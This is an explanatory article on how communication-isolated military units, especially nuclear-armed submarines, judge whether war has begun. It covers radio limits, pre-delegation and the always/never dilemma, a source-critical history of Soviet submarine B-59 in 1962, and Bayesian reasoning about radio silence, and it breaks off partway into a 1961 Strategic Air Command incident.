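# Military units cut off from communications: how they decide whether war has begun or ended

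## Why units lose contact and what they then have to decide

When a submerged submarine misses a scheduled radio broadcast from headquarters, its crew has no direct way to find out why. The transmitter or the submarine's antenna may have failed, or a storm may have drowned out the signal. An enemy may also have destroyed the transmitter and killed the people who write the orders. If the submarine carries nuclear weapons, these explanations call for very different conduct. Radioing home to ask could reveal the submarine's position to anyone hunting it.

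An isolated unit is a crew or machine that can act but cannot currently exchange messages with its headquarters. Silence is the absence of a message that the unit would normally have received by then. Submarines are the best place to start because they normally have a weak link to headquarters. The crew of a missile bunker whose lines have gone dead has much the same problem, as does an uncrewed weapon that has lost its data link.

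### Why contact fails

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. Lincoln Laboratory's *Extremely Low-Frequency Communications* describes the ocean as essentially opaque at all conventional radio frequencies. The usual measure of how far a signal penetrates is the skin depth, the depth at which the field has fallen to 37 per cent of its strength at the surface. The Australian Space Academy gives it in metres as roughly 500 / √(σf), where σ is the conductivity of the water (about 4 siemens per metre for the sea) and f is the frequency in hertz. That comes to 8 centimetres for a short-wave signal at 10 megahertz, 1.8 metres at 20 kilohertz and about 29 metres at 76 hertz.

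Navies therefore broadcast to submarines mainly at very low frequency (VLF), from 3 to 30 kilohertz. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Introduction to HF and Lower Frequencies* says VLF reaches through several metres of water, and the Australian Space Academy says the limit is probably twenty metres. At that depth, a 20-kilohertz signal has passed through eleven skin depths and retains less than a ten-thousandth of its field strength. To receive the broadcast at greater depths, a submarine has to send up an antenna on a buoyant cable or a towed buoy. A captain may also choose to lose contact by diving out of reach of the broadcast, perhaps because he thinks someone is following him.

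Extremely low frequency (ELF) radio, from 30 to 300 hertz, reaches hundreds of metres underwater but carries very little information. In December 1972, engineers from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested ELF reception aboard the submarine USS Tinosa. While submerged in the North Atlantic, the submarine received a twenty-character message from Wisconsin at 0.03 bits per second. At five bits a character, that took nearly an hour. The Association of Old Crows' *The Bat, the Whale, and the Secretive ELF* cites estimates between 0.0001 and 1 bit per second for the American ELF project. The US Navy used its system, which it closed in 2004, mostly to send a prearranged signal or to tell a submarine to come up and listen for more.

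VLF is faster but still slow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Very Low Frequency (VLF)* describes the American submarine broadcast of the 1990s as having up to four channels of 50 bits per second each, or 200 in total, with a sequence of messages that normally lasted two hours. One channel could carry about 45 kilobytes in that time, perhaps 7,500 words of plain text. Gast (2019), in *Evolution of VLF and LF Systems*, also gives 200 bits per second as typical of older equipment and attributes the limit to the antenna. A VLF wave is 10 to 100 kilometres long, so any antenna a navy can build is far too short for it, and one efficient enough to handle the enormous power has only a narrow bandwidth. (Gast sells naval radio systems and argues that newer transmitters can do better.) Such a broadcast has room for orders and some news, but little for background that would help a crew make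 sense of a later gap.

VLF is also one-way, because the transmitting antenna is too big for a submarine to carry. Submarines can transmit at higher frequencies but mostly choose not to. GAO's *The Navy's Strategic Communications Systems* (1979), a study by the auditors of the US Congress, found that missile submarines on alert rarely sent messages because they depended on secrecy to survive. John Weinstein, a US nuclear command official, defended the system in a late-1980s article for the Naval Submarine League and explained that a submarine would not even acknowledge a launch order before firing. Headquarters can therefore send an order without knowing at the time whether anyone has received it.

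In peacetime, American missile submarines hardly ever lose their communications link. GAO reported in 1979 that in Navy tests the chance of getting a message to a submarine on alert was nearly 100 per cent, and in later testimony it found these submarines to be in "essentially constant communication" with the national leadership. Submarines on alert had to receive continuously, but the Navy required those at a lower state of readiness to receive only periodically, so gaps between messages were routine for them.

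Peacetime figures are also a poor guide to the hours after an attack. They depended on fixed shore stations, and GAO judged each station unlikely to survive a nuclear war, although there were enough of them that some might. The Navy relied instead on TACAMO, a fleet of aircraft with VLF transmitters, but GAO found in 1979 that the Navy had let the fleet shrink and deteriorate. Weinstein, writing after some years of modernisation, was far more confident that an order would get through. However, he was arguing for keeping more missiles at sea, and his claim has not been tested in a nuclear war.

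### Four questions that silence leaves open

A crew that has heard nothing has to consider whether war has begun and whether the command that could give it orders still exists. It also has to know what authority it holds while out of contact, and then decide what to do. Concluding that war has begun does not settle the other questions, though it is easy to assume it does.

A crew can make two mistakes about whether war has begun. It can conclude that war has begun when it has not (a false alarm), or that there is still peace when war has begun (a missed war). A false alarm aboard a nuclear-armed submarine could start the war the crew thought had already begun, while a missed war could leave an attack unanswered. By some accounts, the officers of B-59, a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo, came close to acting on a false alarm in October 1962.

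Whether the command still exists is a separate question from whether war has begun. Most wars begin without destroying a government, and a command can also disappear without a war. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, list sudden illness and natural disaster alongside surprise attack among the events that might remove a president and other senior leaders. Decapitation is an attack that destroys a country's leadership or its means of giving orders. These losses are very different for the country, but a submarine crew that hears nothing can't tell from the silence whether the president is dead or a transmitter is wrecked.

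Neither answer automatically gives a commander authority to act. Weinstein quotes a 1984 Navy memo that bars American submarine commanders from firing nuclear weapons without specific authorisation from the president or, if the president is dead or incapacitated, from his successor. Under that rule, a captain who knew that war had begun and that Washington had been destroyed would still have no right to launch. Whether he could launch anyway depended as much on the crew's discipline as on the hardware, because the locks and keys Weinstein describes were all aboard the submarine, held by different officers. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) points out that British practice places more trust in the crew, since a British captain may open a sealed letter from the prime minister once he is satisfied that the country has been destroyed.

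The alternative to waiting for an order is pre-delegated authority, which is permission to use weapons under stated conditions, given before those conditions arise. In a recent example with conventional weapons, Iran struck the port of Duqm in Oman in March 2026, during a war in which American and Israeli strikes had killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the senior leadership. Oman was mediating between the two sides, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the strike was "not our choice". Mishra's *'Not our choice'* reports that Araghchi described the units as "somehow isolated" and acting on general instructions given to them in advance. India TV's *Iran's elite force acting independently?* links that isolation to the killing of the leadership.

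If Araghchi was right, the four answers diverged. War had certainly begun, and enough of the government survived for a minister to give interviews on its behalf. The units had authority to fire, but they used it on a target the government would not have chosen. His account calls for some caution, because a minister explaining an attack on a mediator has good reason to blame units beyond his control. He also said the leadership had already told the forces to be careful about their targets, so it is unclear how isolated they were.

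An American plan from the 1960s had a similar gap on a far larger scale. Feaver and Geers describe Project Furtherance, under which American forces could in some cases answer an attack with all-out nuclear strikes on both the Soviet Union and China "in the event the President has been killed or cannot be found". The phrase "cannot be found" covers a president who is alive but out of reach. These instructions could apparently have led an officer with valid authority to attack a country that had done nothing. In October 1968 Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changes so that the response could fall on one country or the other and a conventional attack would not bring a nuclear reply.

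### Always and never

Nuclear planners are reluctant simply to tell isolated units to hold their fire, because doing so could weaken deterrence. Winnefeld (2019) argues that stable deterrence depends on no country being able to carry out a successful first strike on another. Submarines help a great deal because they are so hard to find that they could survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, which is called a second strike. But an enemy who cannot find the submarines can still attack the people and transmitters that would send them orders. If that were enough to stop the submarines from firing, their ability to hide would do much less to deter an attack.

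So governments have demanded, in Arceneaux's summary, that their nuclear weapons always launch when ordered and never without proper authorisation. Political scientists call this the always/never dilemma, a phrase that Scott Sagan credits to Peter Feaver. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan wrote that political leaders had asked the military "to do the impossible", in a passage that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

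Whether a submarine crew fails by holding its fire depends partly on what "always" means. On Arceneaux's wording, a submarine that holds its fire because nobody sent an order has met both demands. It fails only if headquarters sent an order that did not arrive, and the crew cannot tell which happened. Feaver and Geers use a stronger version, in which the weapons must be available even under the most extreme conditions, such as the aftermath of a surprise attack. On that version, a crew that waits for an order from a government that has been destroyed also fails. Deterrence seems to need the stronger version, since the attack it is meant to prevent might leave nobody to give the order.

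While a unit has contact, the two demands fit together reasonably well, because it fires on a valid order and otherwise does nothing. Once isolated, it can no longer receive the order on which both demands depend. A standing instruction to wait reduces the risk of an unauthorised launch but gives an enemy a reason to cut the link. If the unit is instead told to fire when certain signs appear, the enemy gains much less by cutting the link, but the decision to fire then depends on the unit reading those signs correctly.

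Under a fail-safe arrangement, loss of contact leads to no use of force, while under a fail-deadly one it leads towards the use of force, either alone or together with other evidence. The Soviet Perimeter system, which treated lost contact with the leadership as one condition for a launch, is fail-deadly. North Korea has put something similar into law. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) quotes a provision for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces endangers the leader's command and control. The trigger there is danger to the command rather than loss of contact, and the wording of the law does not show whether any machinery or standing order exists to carry it out.

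Pre-delegation lets a leader authorise commanders in advance to act when they cannot get an order in time, while keeping some control over what they do. In May 1957, Dwight Eisenhower authorised American forces to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances when urgency "clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or someone empowered to act for him. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held authority of this kind between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. They argue that pre-delegation keeps the action legal, because the instructions stand in for the order the president would presumably have given, and that he can make those instructions as narrow as he likes. They add that it costs very little compared with a communications network that could survive every conceivable attack.

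Allowing commanders to launch when contact is lost makes it harder to ensure that nuclear weapons are never used without authorisation. A commander who is to act after all contact has gone must already have everything needed to issue a valid launch order. Feaver and Geers observe that he must therefore be able to make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below him. The remaining safeguards are his integrity and his judgement of whether the conditions for launch have been met. Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. That would have been a pre-emptive strike rather than retaliation after the president's death. Arceneaux argues that states which delegate early in a crisis raise the risk of nuclear use even if neither side has crossed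 an established red line.

For these reasons, Feaver and Geers find the case for pre-delegation much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped air defence missiles. These had to be fired within minutes to be of any use, and they would have exploded mostly in American and Canadian airspace. The United States reportedly planned in 1976 to withdraw some or all of its delegations, and it is not publicly known whether any remain.

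Leaders still face pressure to delegate. North Korea's constitution, as amended in May 2026, allows Kim Jong Un to delegate the use of nuclear weapons to a state command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) interprets this as a possible response to the threat of decapitation and to the danger that launchers which scatter to survive will lose contact with the central command. It is unclear whether Kim would actually give up the decision. In principle, delegated authority returns to the political leadership as soon as reliable contact is restored, but Feaver and Geers doubt that this would be easy to manage in a fast-moving crisis.

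## Submarine B-59 in October 1962: what the crew knew, heard and nearly did

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines, B-4, B-36, B-59 and B-130, left the Kola Bay in the Arctic for the Cuban port of Mariel. They were part of the secret operation that was bringing Soviet missiles to the island. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of which had a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, roughly the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. On the evening of 27 October, B-59 surfaced among the American destroyers that had been hunting it. By several accounts its captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided that evening that war had begun, or might have, and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo.

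If so, this was a false alarm. American logs, cables and pilots' reports document the hunt well, but nobody on the American side could observe what happened inside the submarine. The evidence for that comes from a few Soviet officers, who began to talk about it more than thirty years later and disagree on important points.

### From Kennedy's speech to the last dive

President Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of Cuba on the evening of 22 October, to start on the 24th. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was travelling aboard B-59. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a talk he gave in Moscow in October 1997, he said that naval headquarters in Moscow radioed the submarines on the 23rd and ordered them to take up patrol areas near the Bahamas. In the same message, headquarters warned the captains of American provocations and told them to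 stay on full alert and out of sight.

Contact with Moscow was poor from the start. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, describes a fixed daily broadcast at midnight Moscow time, which was four in the afternoon where the submarines were. To receive it, a submarine had to come up to periscope depth in daylight and raise an antenna. At least one captain asked headquarters to broadcast after dark instead, without success. Sending was even harder. B-36 needed forty-eight attempts to get a report through after it had surfaced.

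Moscow sent orders but almost no news, so the crews listened to American commercial radio. B-59 was well equipped for this, with a nine-man radio intercept group under Vadim Orlov, a 25-year-old officer who had lived in the United States as a child. Accounts differ on how alarming the crews found the news. Arkhipov said they judged the situation tense but learned that it had been on the verge of war only after their return, when an admiral told them nobody had expected them back alive. Peace News, drawing on Serhii Plokhy's history *Nuclear Folly*, reports that after the last news on 25 October the crew believed war might be about to begin or might already have begun. Arkhipov was there, but he played down the danger throughout his talk. The difference matters because a crew that already half expects war needs much less evidence to conclude that it has begun.

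An American patrol aircraft spotted B-59 on the surface at dusk on 25 October, about 350 miles south-west of Bermuda. Peace News says that the submarine dived that day and then could not communicate with the outside world for two days. The American records suggest a shorter gap. Drent cites a pilot's report that has B-59 on the surface in heavy rain until about nine in the morning on 27 October, when a carrier aircraft sighted it and it dived. A submarine on the surface can listen to the radio, so the crew may have been able to hear American stations until about twelve hours before they surfaced among the destroyers. None of the witnesses says whether they did. (Drent also writes that the Americans held the submarine down for eighteen hours, which fits neither version.)

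The rest of that day is the best documented. Aircraft from the carrier USS Randolph tracked B-59 with sonobuoys (floating microphones) and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. In mid-afternoon a pilot saw its snorkel, the tube that draws in air while a diesel submarine is submerged, but it promptly disappeared. This was close to the time of the Moscow broadcast, so the crew may well have missed the broadcast. Three helicopters and then three destroyers joined the hunt. According to Stricker's *Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023), the destroyer USS Beale met the submarine at 4:49 p.m. and signalled with practice depth charges and hand grenades for four hours, until B-59 surfaced at 8:59. Stricker dates this to 29 October, but the ships' logs record it on the 27th.

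Orlov described these hours to the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, and the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, provides the account in English as *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. By his account, the batteries were almost flat and only the emergency lights worked. The temperature was 45 to 50 degrees Celsius in most compartments and up to 60 in the engine room, and officers on duty fainted one after another. Orlov called the carbon dioxide level practically deadly. Arkhipov remembered similar heat but gave a carbon dioxide figure of 1.2 per cent, apparently the level reached, which is many times the level in fresh air but well below a lethal one.

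### A signal whose meaning the crew may not have known

The explosions were meant as a signal to surface. Navies had no agreed way in 1962 to tell an unidentified submarine to come up, so the US Navy devised one. The notice describing it, dated 24 October and published by the National Security Archive (2012), stated that American forces would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals" and that a submerged submarine that heard them should surface on an easterly course. The State Department sent the notice to other governments, including the Soviet foreign ministry. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) quotes President Kennedy's brother Robert, who wrote that the few minutes spent discussing these charges were "the time of greatest worry to the President".

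In a series of interviews, the Soviet commanders said that they never received the notice explaining the procedure for signaling with explosions. Stricker accepts this and blames the Soviet bureaucracy. But Drent writes that Savitsky had received the procedure through Moscow's submarine broadcast, and Peace News says that B-59 had it before diving on 25 October.

Drent and Peace News may not be independent sources for the claim that B-59 had the notice. Drent's only source for the broadcast is Peter Huchthausen's *October Fury* (2002), which says that Moscow relayed the procedure on 25 October. Huchthausen was a junior officer on one of the American destroyers and interviewed thirteen Russian officers, but Drent warns that the book is written like a novel, with much imagined dialogue. Peace News gives no source for its statement. Its new material comes from Plokhy, but the date it gives matches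 Huchthausen's. The claim could therefore rest entirely on one rather unreliable book. The commanders also had a personal stake in the question, since a captain who knew the charges were harmless would look much worse for reaching for a nuclear torpedo. Russian documents on the deployment might settle the matter, but they were still classified in 2022.

The crews' behaviour is weak evidence of whether their captains knew the signal code. The crews of all three submarines that the Americans brought to the surface ignored the signals for hours, as they might have done if their captains had never heard of the code or if they knew it but had orders to stay hidden.

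Even a crew that had the notice could have been in doubt. The notice specified four or five charges, but B-59 heard explosions for about four hours. Orlov said it was like sitting in a metal barrel being hit with a sledgehammer, and that the last blast was stronger than the others. Drent suggests that the destroyers overhead were dropping their charges closer than the aircraft had. John Peterson, who had been a lieutenant on the Beale, gave another explanation at a conference in Havana in 2002, according to a press article posted by the National Security Archive. He said that he and his crew resented having to use practice charges that only made a loud bang, so they packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes. The tubes held the grenades shut until they had sunk a couple of hundred metres, so they went off next to the hull.

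An earlier American assurance that small explosions were harmless would also have been of little use to Savitsky if he suspected that fighting had started since his last news. He would have needed to know that there was still peace before he could trust the assurance.

### What the orders allowed

Arkhipov quoted the written instructions in his talk. Point 8 required a captain to keep his weapons ready for battle during the passage and allowed him to use conventional weapons on an order from the navy's commander-in-chief, "or in case of an armed attack at the submarine". This pre-delegated authority left the captain to judge what counted as an armed attack, but it did not cover the nuclear torpedo. Mozgovoi, whom Drent follows here, says a captain could use that only on a special order from the minister of defence.

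Ryurik Ketov, who commanded B-4, remembered much looser rules. Stricker quotes him as saying that Vice-Admiral A. I. Rassokha told the captains to write down three cases in which they should use the nuclear torpedo: a hole in the hull below the water, a hole above it made by gunfire after the submarine had surfaced, or an order from Moscow. Rassokha then advised them to "use the nuclear weapons first" and work out afterwards what to do next. Huchthausen also reports that the oral and written rules differed, but he presents the oral ones in an imagined conversation. Later in his book, a captain opens his sealed orders and finds the stricter version.

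Ketov was recalling a conversation from decades earlier, and no document supports his account. Neither version of the rules would have allowed Savitsky to fire the nuclear torpedo on 27 October, because he had no order from Moscow and none of the witnesses mentions a hole in the hull. But a captain who had heard an admiral give the advice Ketov described might expect his superiors to forgive him for firing too soon.

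In the popular version of the story, three officers also had to consent before B-59 could fire: Savitsky, Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov. Peace News states this as fact but gives no source. The best support comes from Svetlana Savranskaya, who directs the National Security Archive's Russian programmes and has interviewed several of the submariners. She told the press in 2022 that two other officers would have had to confirm an order from Savitsky. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of Plokhy's history, instead describes a private agreement among the three men to vote, and adds that Plokhy does not confirm the vote. Such an agreement would have bound Savitsky much less than a rule from headquarters.

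Neither point 8 nor Rassokha's advice mentions consent, and Orlov says only that Savitsky consulted the other two. A rule requiring consent may have existed, but it is undocumented. Even without such a rule, Arkhipov's standing could explain why Savitsky listened to him. Peace News and Arms Control Wonk both call Arkhipov commander of the whole group, while Drent describes him as sharing command of the submarine. He was the brigade's chief of staff. There is better evidence for a physical check. Stricker says that the nuclear torpedoes were not fully ready for combat and that each had its own officer, who slept beside it and was the only person carrying the keys needed to load it.

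### Five witnesses

Savitsky died without leaving a public account. The table sets out what the main witnesses said about his order.

| Witness | Post in October 1962 | When he spoke | When Savitsky gave the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov | Head of the radio intercept group on B-59 | To Mozgovoi by 1995; fuller account published in 2002 | Under water |
| Vasily Arkhipov | Brigade chief of staff, on the conning tower with Savitsky | October 1997 | Mentions no such order |
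| Ryurik Ketov | Captain of B-4, not aboard B-59 | Interview in July 2012 | After surfacing |
| Anatoly Leonenko | Commander of a torpedo unit on B-59 | After Orlov | Twice, as Plokhy's readers report him |
| Viktor Mikhailov | Head of the navigation group on B-59 | After Orlov | Under water, and perhaps again on the surface |

In Orlov's account, Savitsky had endured about four hours of explosions and could not reach the General Staff. He summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready. He shouted, "Maybe the war has already started up there," and said the crew would die but would sink all the enemy ships. Then he calmed down, talked to Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Peace News reports that Leonenko and Mikhailov also remembered Savitsky giving an order under water and then changing his mind.

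The other story begins after B-59 surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022) bases it mainly on Savranskaya's interview with Ketov. Savitsky and Arkhipov had gone up to the conning tower, where low-flying aircraft dazzled them with searchlights and seemed to open fire. Savitsky thought war had started and called for an urgent dive and for torpedo number one, which was nuclear. The signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get down quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down.

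According to Peace News, Leonenko also remembered the signals officer getting stuck, but behind Savitsky, who had already reached the control room. The accounts also differ on whether the crew began to carry out Savitsky's order. In Ketov's version, Savitsky gave it on a staircase and it never reached the man in charge of the torpedo. Peace News, following Plokhy, reports that the crew prepared to fire at the destroyer USS Cony and closed the torpedo tube doors only after Arkhipov shouted down to stop.

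Ketov was on another submarine and must have learned all this from somebody else. The Archive says that none of the four men who describe the order saw the exchange on the tower. It also counts Orlov among those who confirm that Savitsky ordered a dive, but Orlov's published account has no dive from the surface and places the torpedo order before the submarine surfaced, so he cannot easily serve as a witness to both stories. Arkhipov was the only man on the tower who lived to speak in public. He mentioned a nuclear torpedo only when citing the headline of Mozgovoi's first article, which he was attacking as a slander on the Soviet navy.

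The witnesses also disagree with the American records about the gunfire. Arkhipov said that aircraft made twelve passes, some only 20 to 30 metres above the tower, and fired more than 300 cannon shells. Mozgovoi's sources blamed the Randolph's Tracker aircraft, but Drent finds this impossible to believe, since Trackers carried no machine guns and the post-flight reports mention no firing. In Peace News's retelling of Leonenko's account, the fire came from a Neptune, a larger land-based patrol aircraft, to which Drent's objection does not apply. Mikhailov also remembered tracer bullets, but Tara Ross, in another retelling of Plokhy, says these were flares. Gary Slaughter, a signaller on the Cony, recalled that the Neptune dropped incendiary devices to trigger its cameras, producing blinding flashes. Men who had just come up from a dark, stifling submarine could easily have mistaken these for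 gunfire. After the flashes, Slaughter sent his captain's apology by signal lamp, and B-59 acknowledged it.

### How close it came

Savranskaya believes that the incident on the tower happened and was dangerous. She reads Arkhipov's talk as an implicit confirmation by a man who was trying to avoid the subject. She also has a draft report that the commanders prepared in December 1962 for a briefing in Moscow. There is no mention in it of any incident on B-59, and the Archive concludes that the commanders meant to keep it secret. They may have, and there is other evidence that they suppressed the story for decades. But the omission adds little to the case that the incident happened, because the report would also contain no mention of one if nothing had happened.

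Burr and Blanton reported in 2002 that other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given the order Orlov described. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, Voorhees (2023) compares nine published accounts and finds many contradictions among them. He concludes that no participant deserves to be called "the man who saved the world" and that the peaceful outcome was not due to luck. The Cold War historian Sergey Radchenko, in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas), likewise calls the evidence "contradictory oral history" and agrees with an unnamed historian that the chance of nuclear war resulting from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small". Voorhees may be that historian, but this is a guess.

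The two sides are partly answering different questions. A nuclear war would have required Savitsky to give the order and stick to it, his officers to carry it out, and the United States to reply in kind and keep going. Savranskaya's evidence is mostly about whether he gave the order. An American nuclear response was quite possible, since the American carriers had nuclear depth charges aboard and a retired US admiral told Burr that there would have been one. Savranskaya has argued the same, in remarks that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser quotes. It is more doubtful that Savitsky would have stuck to the order or that his officers would have carried it out. Every account that includes an order also has Savitsky giving it up, within minutes in the version set on the tower and after a conversation in the version set under water. He probably ordered the torpedo made ready at least once, since three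 men from his crew remembered it, but it is much less clear that he would have fired it.

Around 30 October, American destroyers were dropping practice charges on the submarine B-130 when its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one. The weapon's security officer warned him that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov later told his subordinates that he had never meant to use it, "because we would go up with it if we did". He had given the order to impress the political officer. Burr and Blanton take the story from Huchthausen, so the usual caution applies. But if it is true, a Soviet captain that week ordered his nuclear torpedo prepared without intending to fire it, and an officer listening from another compartment would have heard just what Orlov heard.

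The Americans also misread the other side's actions. Sonar operators on the destroyer USS Blandy at first took B-130's decoys for torpedoes, and their captain prepared to fire his own weapons. When the submarine surfaced, a sailor swung one of the Blandy's gun mountings towards it, and Shumkov prepared to fire torpedoes. Both misunderstandings happened between crews that could easily see or hear each other, and the Americans had good contact with their headquarters.

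### How much of this was due to silence

Savitsky's reported words suggest that he did not know whether war had begun, and the lack of radio contact helps to explain why. B-59 was hiding from aircraft at a depth where it could not receive radio, so he would have heard nothing from Moscow in peace or in war. The silence therefore gave him hardly any reason to think that war had begun (in the terms of the next section, its likelihood ratio was close to one). The harm was that he could not hear American radio either. A few minutes of ordinary broadcasts would have been strong evidence that no nuclear war had started.

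The explosions pointed towards war. B-36 is a rough comparison. It carried the same type of nuclear torpedo and was about as hot, and American ships held it under for thirty-five hours, considerably longer than B-59. There is no comparable story of its captain ordering the torpedo prepared. One difference may be that USS Speed, an American ship tracking B-36, reported on 30 October that it had not tried the special surfacing signals, which it regarded as part of a quarantine that had been lifted. However, Drent implies that all three submarines heard such signals at some point, and comparing two submarines with different captains proves very little. The comparison still fits the idea that isolation and exhaustion were not enough on their own.

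Exhaustion probably affected the crew's tempers more than their beliefs. Orlov describes Savitsky as worn out and furious, and says he mentioned the war partly to justify an order he had already given. Orlov thought the greater danger was an accident involving tired men and failing machinery. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) also lists malfunctioning equipment, along with unreliable communications, among the circumstances that might have led the commanders to consider using nuclear weapons.

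The captains also had orders to stay hidden, so surfacing counted as a failure and they had a reason to ignore the one signal that could have ended the chase. In Orlov's account, Savitsky's outburst ended with a vow not to disgrace the navy. Stricker quotes a view from the Soviet side that some officers in the command would have preferred the submarines to use their weapons rather than let the Americans force them to surface. All of this mattered much more because headquarters had put a nuclear torpedo aboard each submarine a few days before they sailed.

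How much the lack of communications mattered also depends on when Savitsky gave the order. Under water, he had no way to check whether the explosions meant war. On the tower, he still had no word from Moscow, but he could see the American ships and they could signal to him. If he gave the order there, a few seconds of light and noise misled him, and a commander who had been in perfect contact with Moscow an hour earlier could have made the same mistake.

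### If the submarine had dived at once

Arkhipov ended his account of the tower by saying that, after the first burst of gunfire, the commander could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive. Once the submarine was under, nobody would have thought to ask whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or around it. "That is war," he said. By his account, this did not happen because the searchlights had blinded Savitsky, who could not give any orders. By the time he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. This contradicts Ketov, whose account has Savitsky shouting orders at that moment.

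The first half of the hypothetical is convincing. A dive would have kept the crew from seeing the aircraft firing wide and the Cony's signal lamp, the evidence that corrected their mistake. The destroyers would presumably have responded with more explosive charges, which the crew would have taken as a continuation of the attack.

Someone would probably have questioned it, though. An undamaged hull would have been odd after a real attack with hundreds of shells at such short range. If Orlov is right, Savitsky had also been submerged and apparently under attack no more than a few hours earlier, and had consulted two other officers and backed down. B-59 had also surfaced with almost no battery charge, so it would soon have had to come up again.

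Under point 8 of his orders, Savitsky could respond to an armed attack with conventional torpedoes without asking anyone, and he had 21 of them. The nuclear torpedo required an order from Moscow or, as Ketov recalled, a hole in the hull. If an immediate dive had led to shooting, Savitsky would therefore most likely have fired a conventional torpedo at an American destroyer rather than the nuclear one. He would have done so on the most dangerous day of the crisis, with good reason to think that his written orders allowed it.

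## How much silence proves

Unlike the crew of B-59, a crew that listens at the right depth and hour, with an antenna that worked yesterday, can learn something from silence. Because the crew expected a message, its absence is some evidence that the sender has gone. Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory, gives a way to calculate how strong that evidence is.

### One silent channel

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

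odds of war after the silence = odds of war before the silence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the silence is if war has begun than if it has not. The prior is the probability of war before the silence.

The numbers in the worked examples below are invented. Suppose a full day without messages has a probability of 0.9 if war has begun, since an attack would probably knock out the transmitter, and 0.01 if there is peace. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. On an ordinary day the crew might put the prior probability of war at 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 90 gives odds of 90 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.9 per cent. In a crisis the crew might start from 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. The same silence then gives odds of 90 to 99, or a probability of about 48 per cent.

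Silence can be ninety times more likely in war than in peace and still leave war improbable, because peaceful days are so much more common. In a million ordinary days, war would begin on 100, and the crew would hear nothing on 90 of them. It would also hear nothing on 9,999 of the 999,900 peaceful days. For every silent day that meant war, about 111 would mean a fault or bad weather.

### Two silent channels

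If the submarine listens on two channels that fail independently and both go silent, the crew can multiply the two likelihood ratios, which gives 90 × 90 = 8,100. The ordinary prior then becomes odds of 8,100 to 9,999, or a probability of about 45 per cent.

That multiplication is wrong if one fault can silence both channels. A common-cause failure is one fault that silences or falsifies several apparently separate sources at once. Suppose each channel is still silent on one peaceful day in a hundred, but half of those silences come from a fault in a receiver that both channels share. The calculation then runs as follows:

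1. The shared fault occurs with probability 0.005 and silences both channels.
2. Otherwise each channel fails by itself with a probability of about 0.005, so both do so on the same day with a probability of about 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025.
3. The probability that both are silent in peace is therefore about 0.005025, some fifty times the 0.0001 that independent channels would give.
4. The probability that both are silent in war is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, if the attack hits them independently.
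5. The likelihood ratio is 0.81 / 0.005025, or about 161.
6. The ordinary prior becomes odds of 161 to 9,999, or about 1.6 per cent.

| What the crew observes | Likelihood ratio | Probability of war, ordinary day | Probability of war, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One silent channel | 90 | 0.9% | 48% |
| Two silent channels, independent | 8,100 | 45% | 99% |
| Two silent channels, shared receiver fault | 161 | 1.6% | 62% |

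A third silent channel on the same receiver would actually lower the ordinary-day figure, to about 1.4 per cent. If two channels have gone silent in peacetime, the receiver is almost certainly to blame and will silence the third as well, whereas in war the third has one chance in ten of surviving. (This again assumes that an attack hits each channel separately. If one warhead would destroy all the transmitters, the third channel adds next to nothing either way.)

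A 1987 study by Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, found that redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false information at the same time unless they shared a failure mode. In that case, the system might defeat itself (summarised in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2018).

### The morning of 24 November 1961

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's nuclear bombers, had a common-cause failure at its headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), the first public account, appeared in the Washington Star four months later. It gave no exact date but placed the failure late the previous autumn, at the height of a crisis over Berlin. At five in the morning, lights on a signal board indicated a fault in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), the Arctic radar stations that watched for Soviet missiles and that an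 enemy might well destroy first. The officers tried to check with air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs and found those lines dead too.

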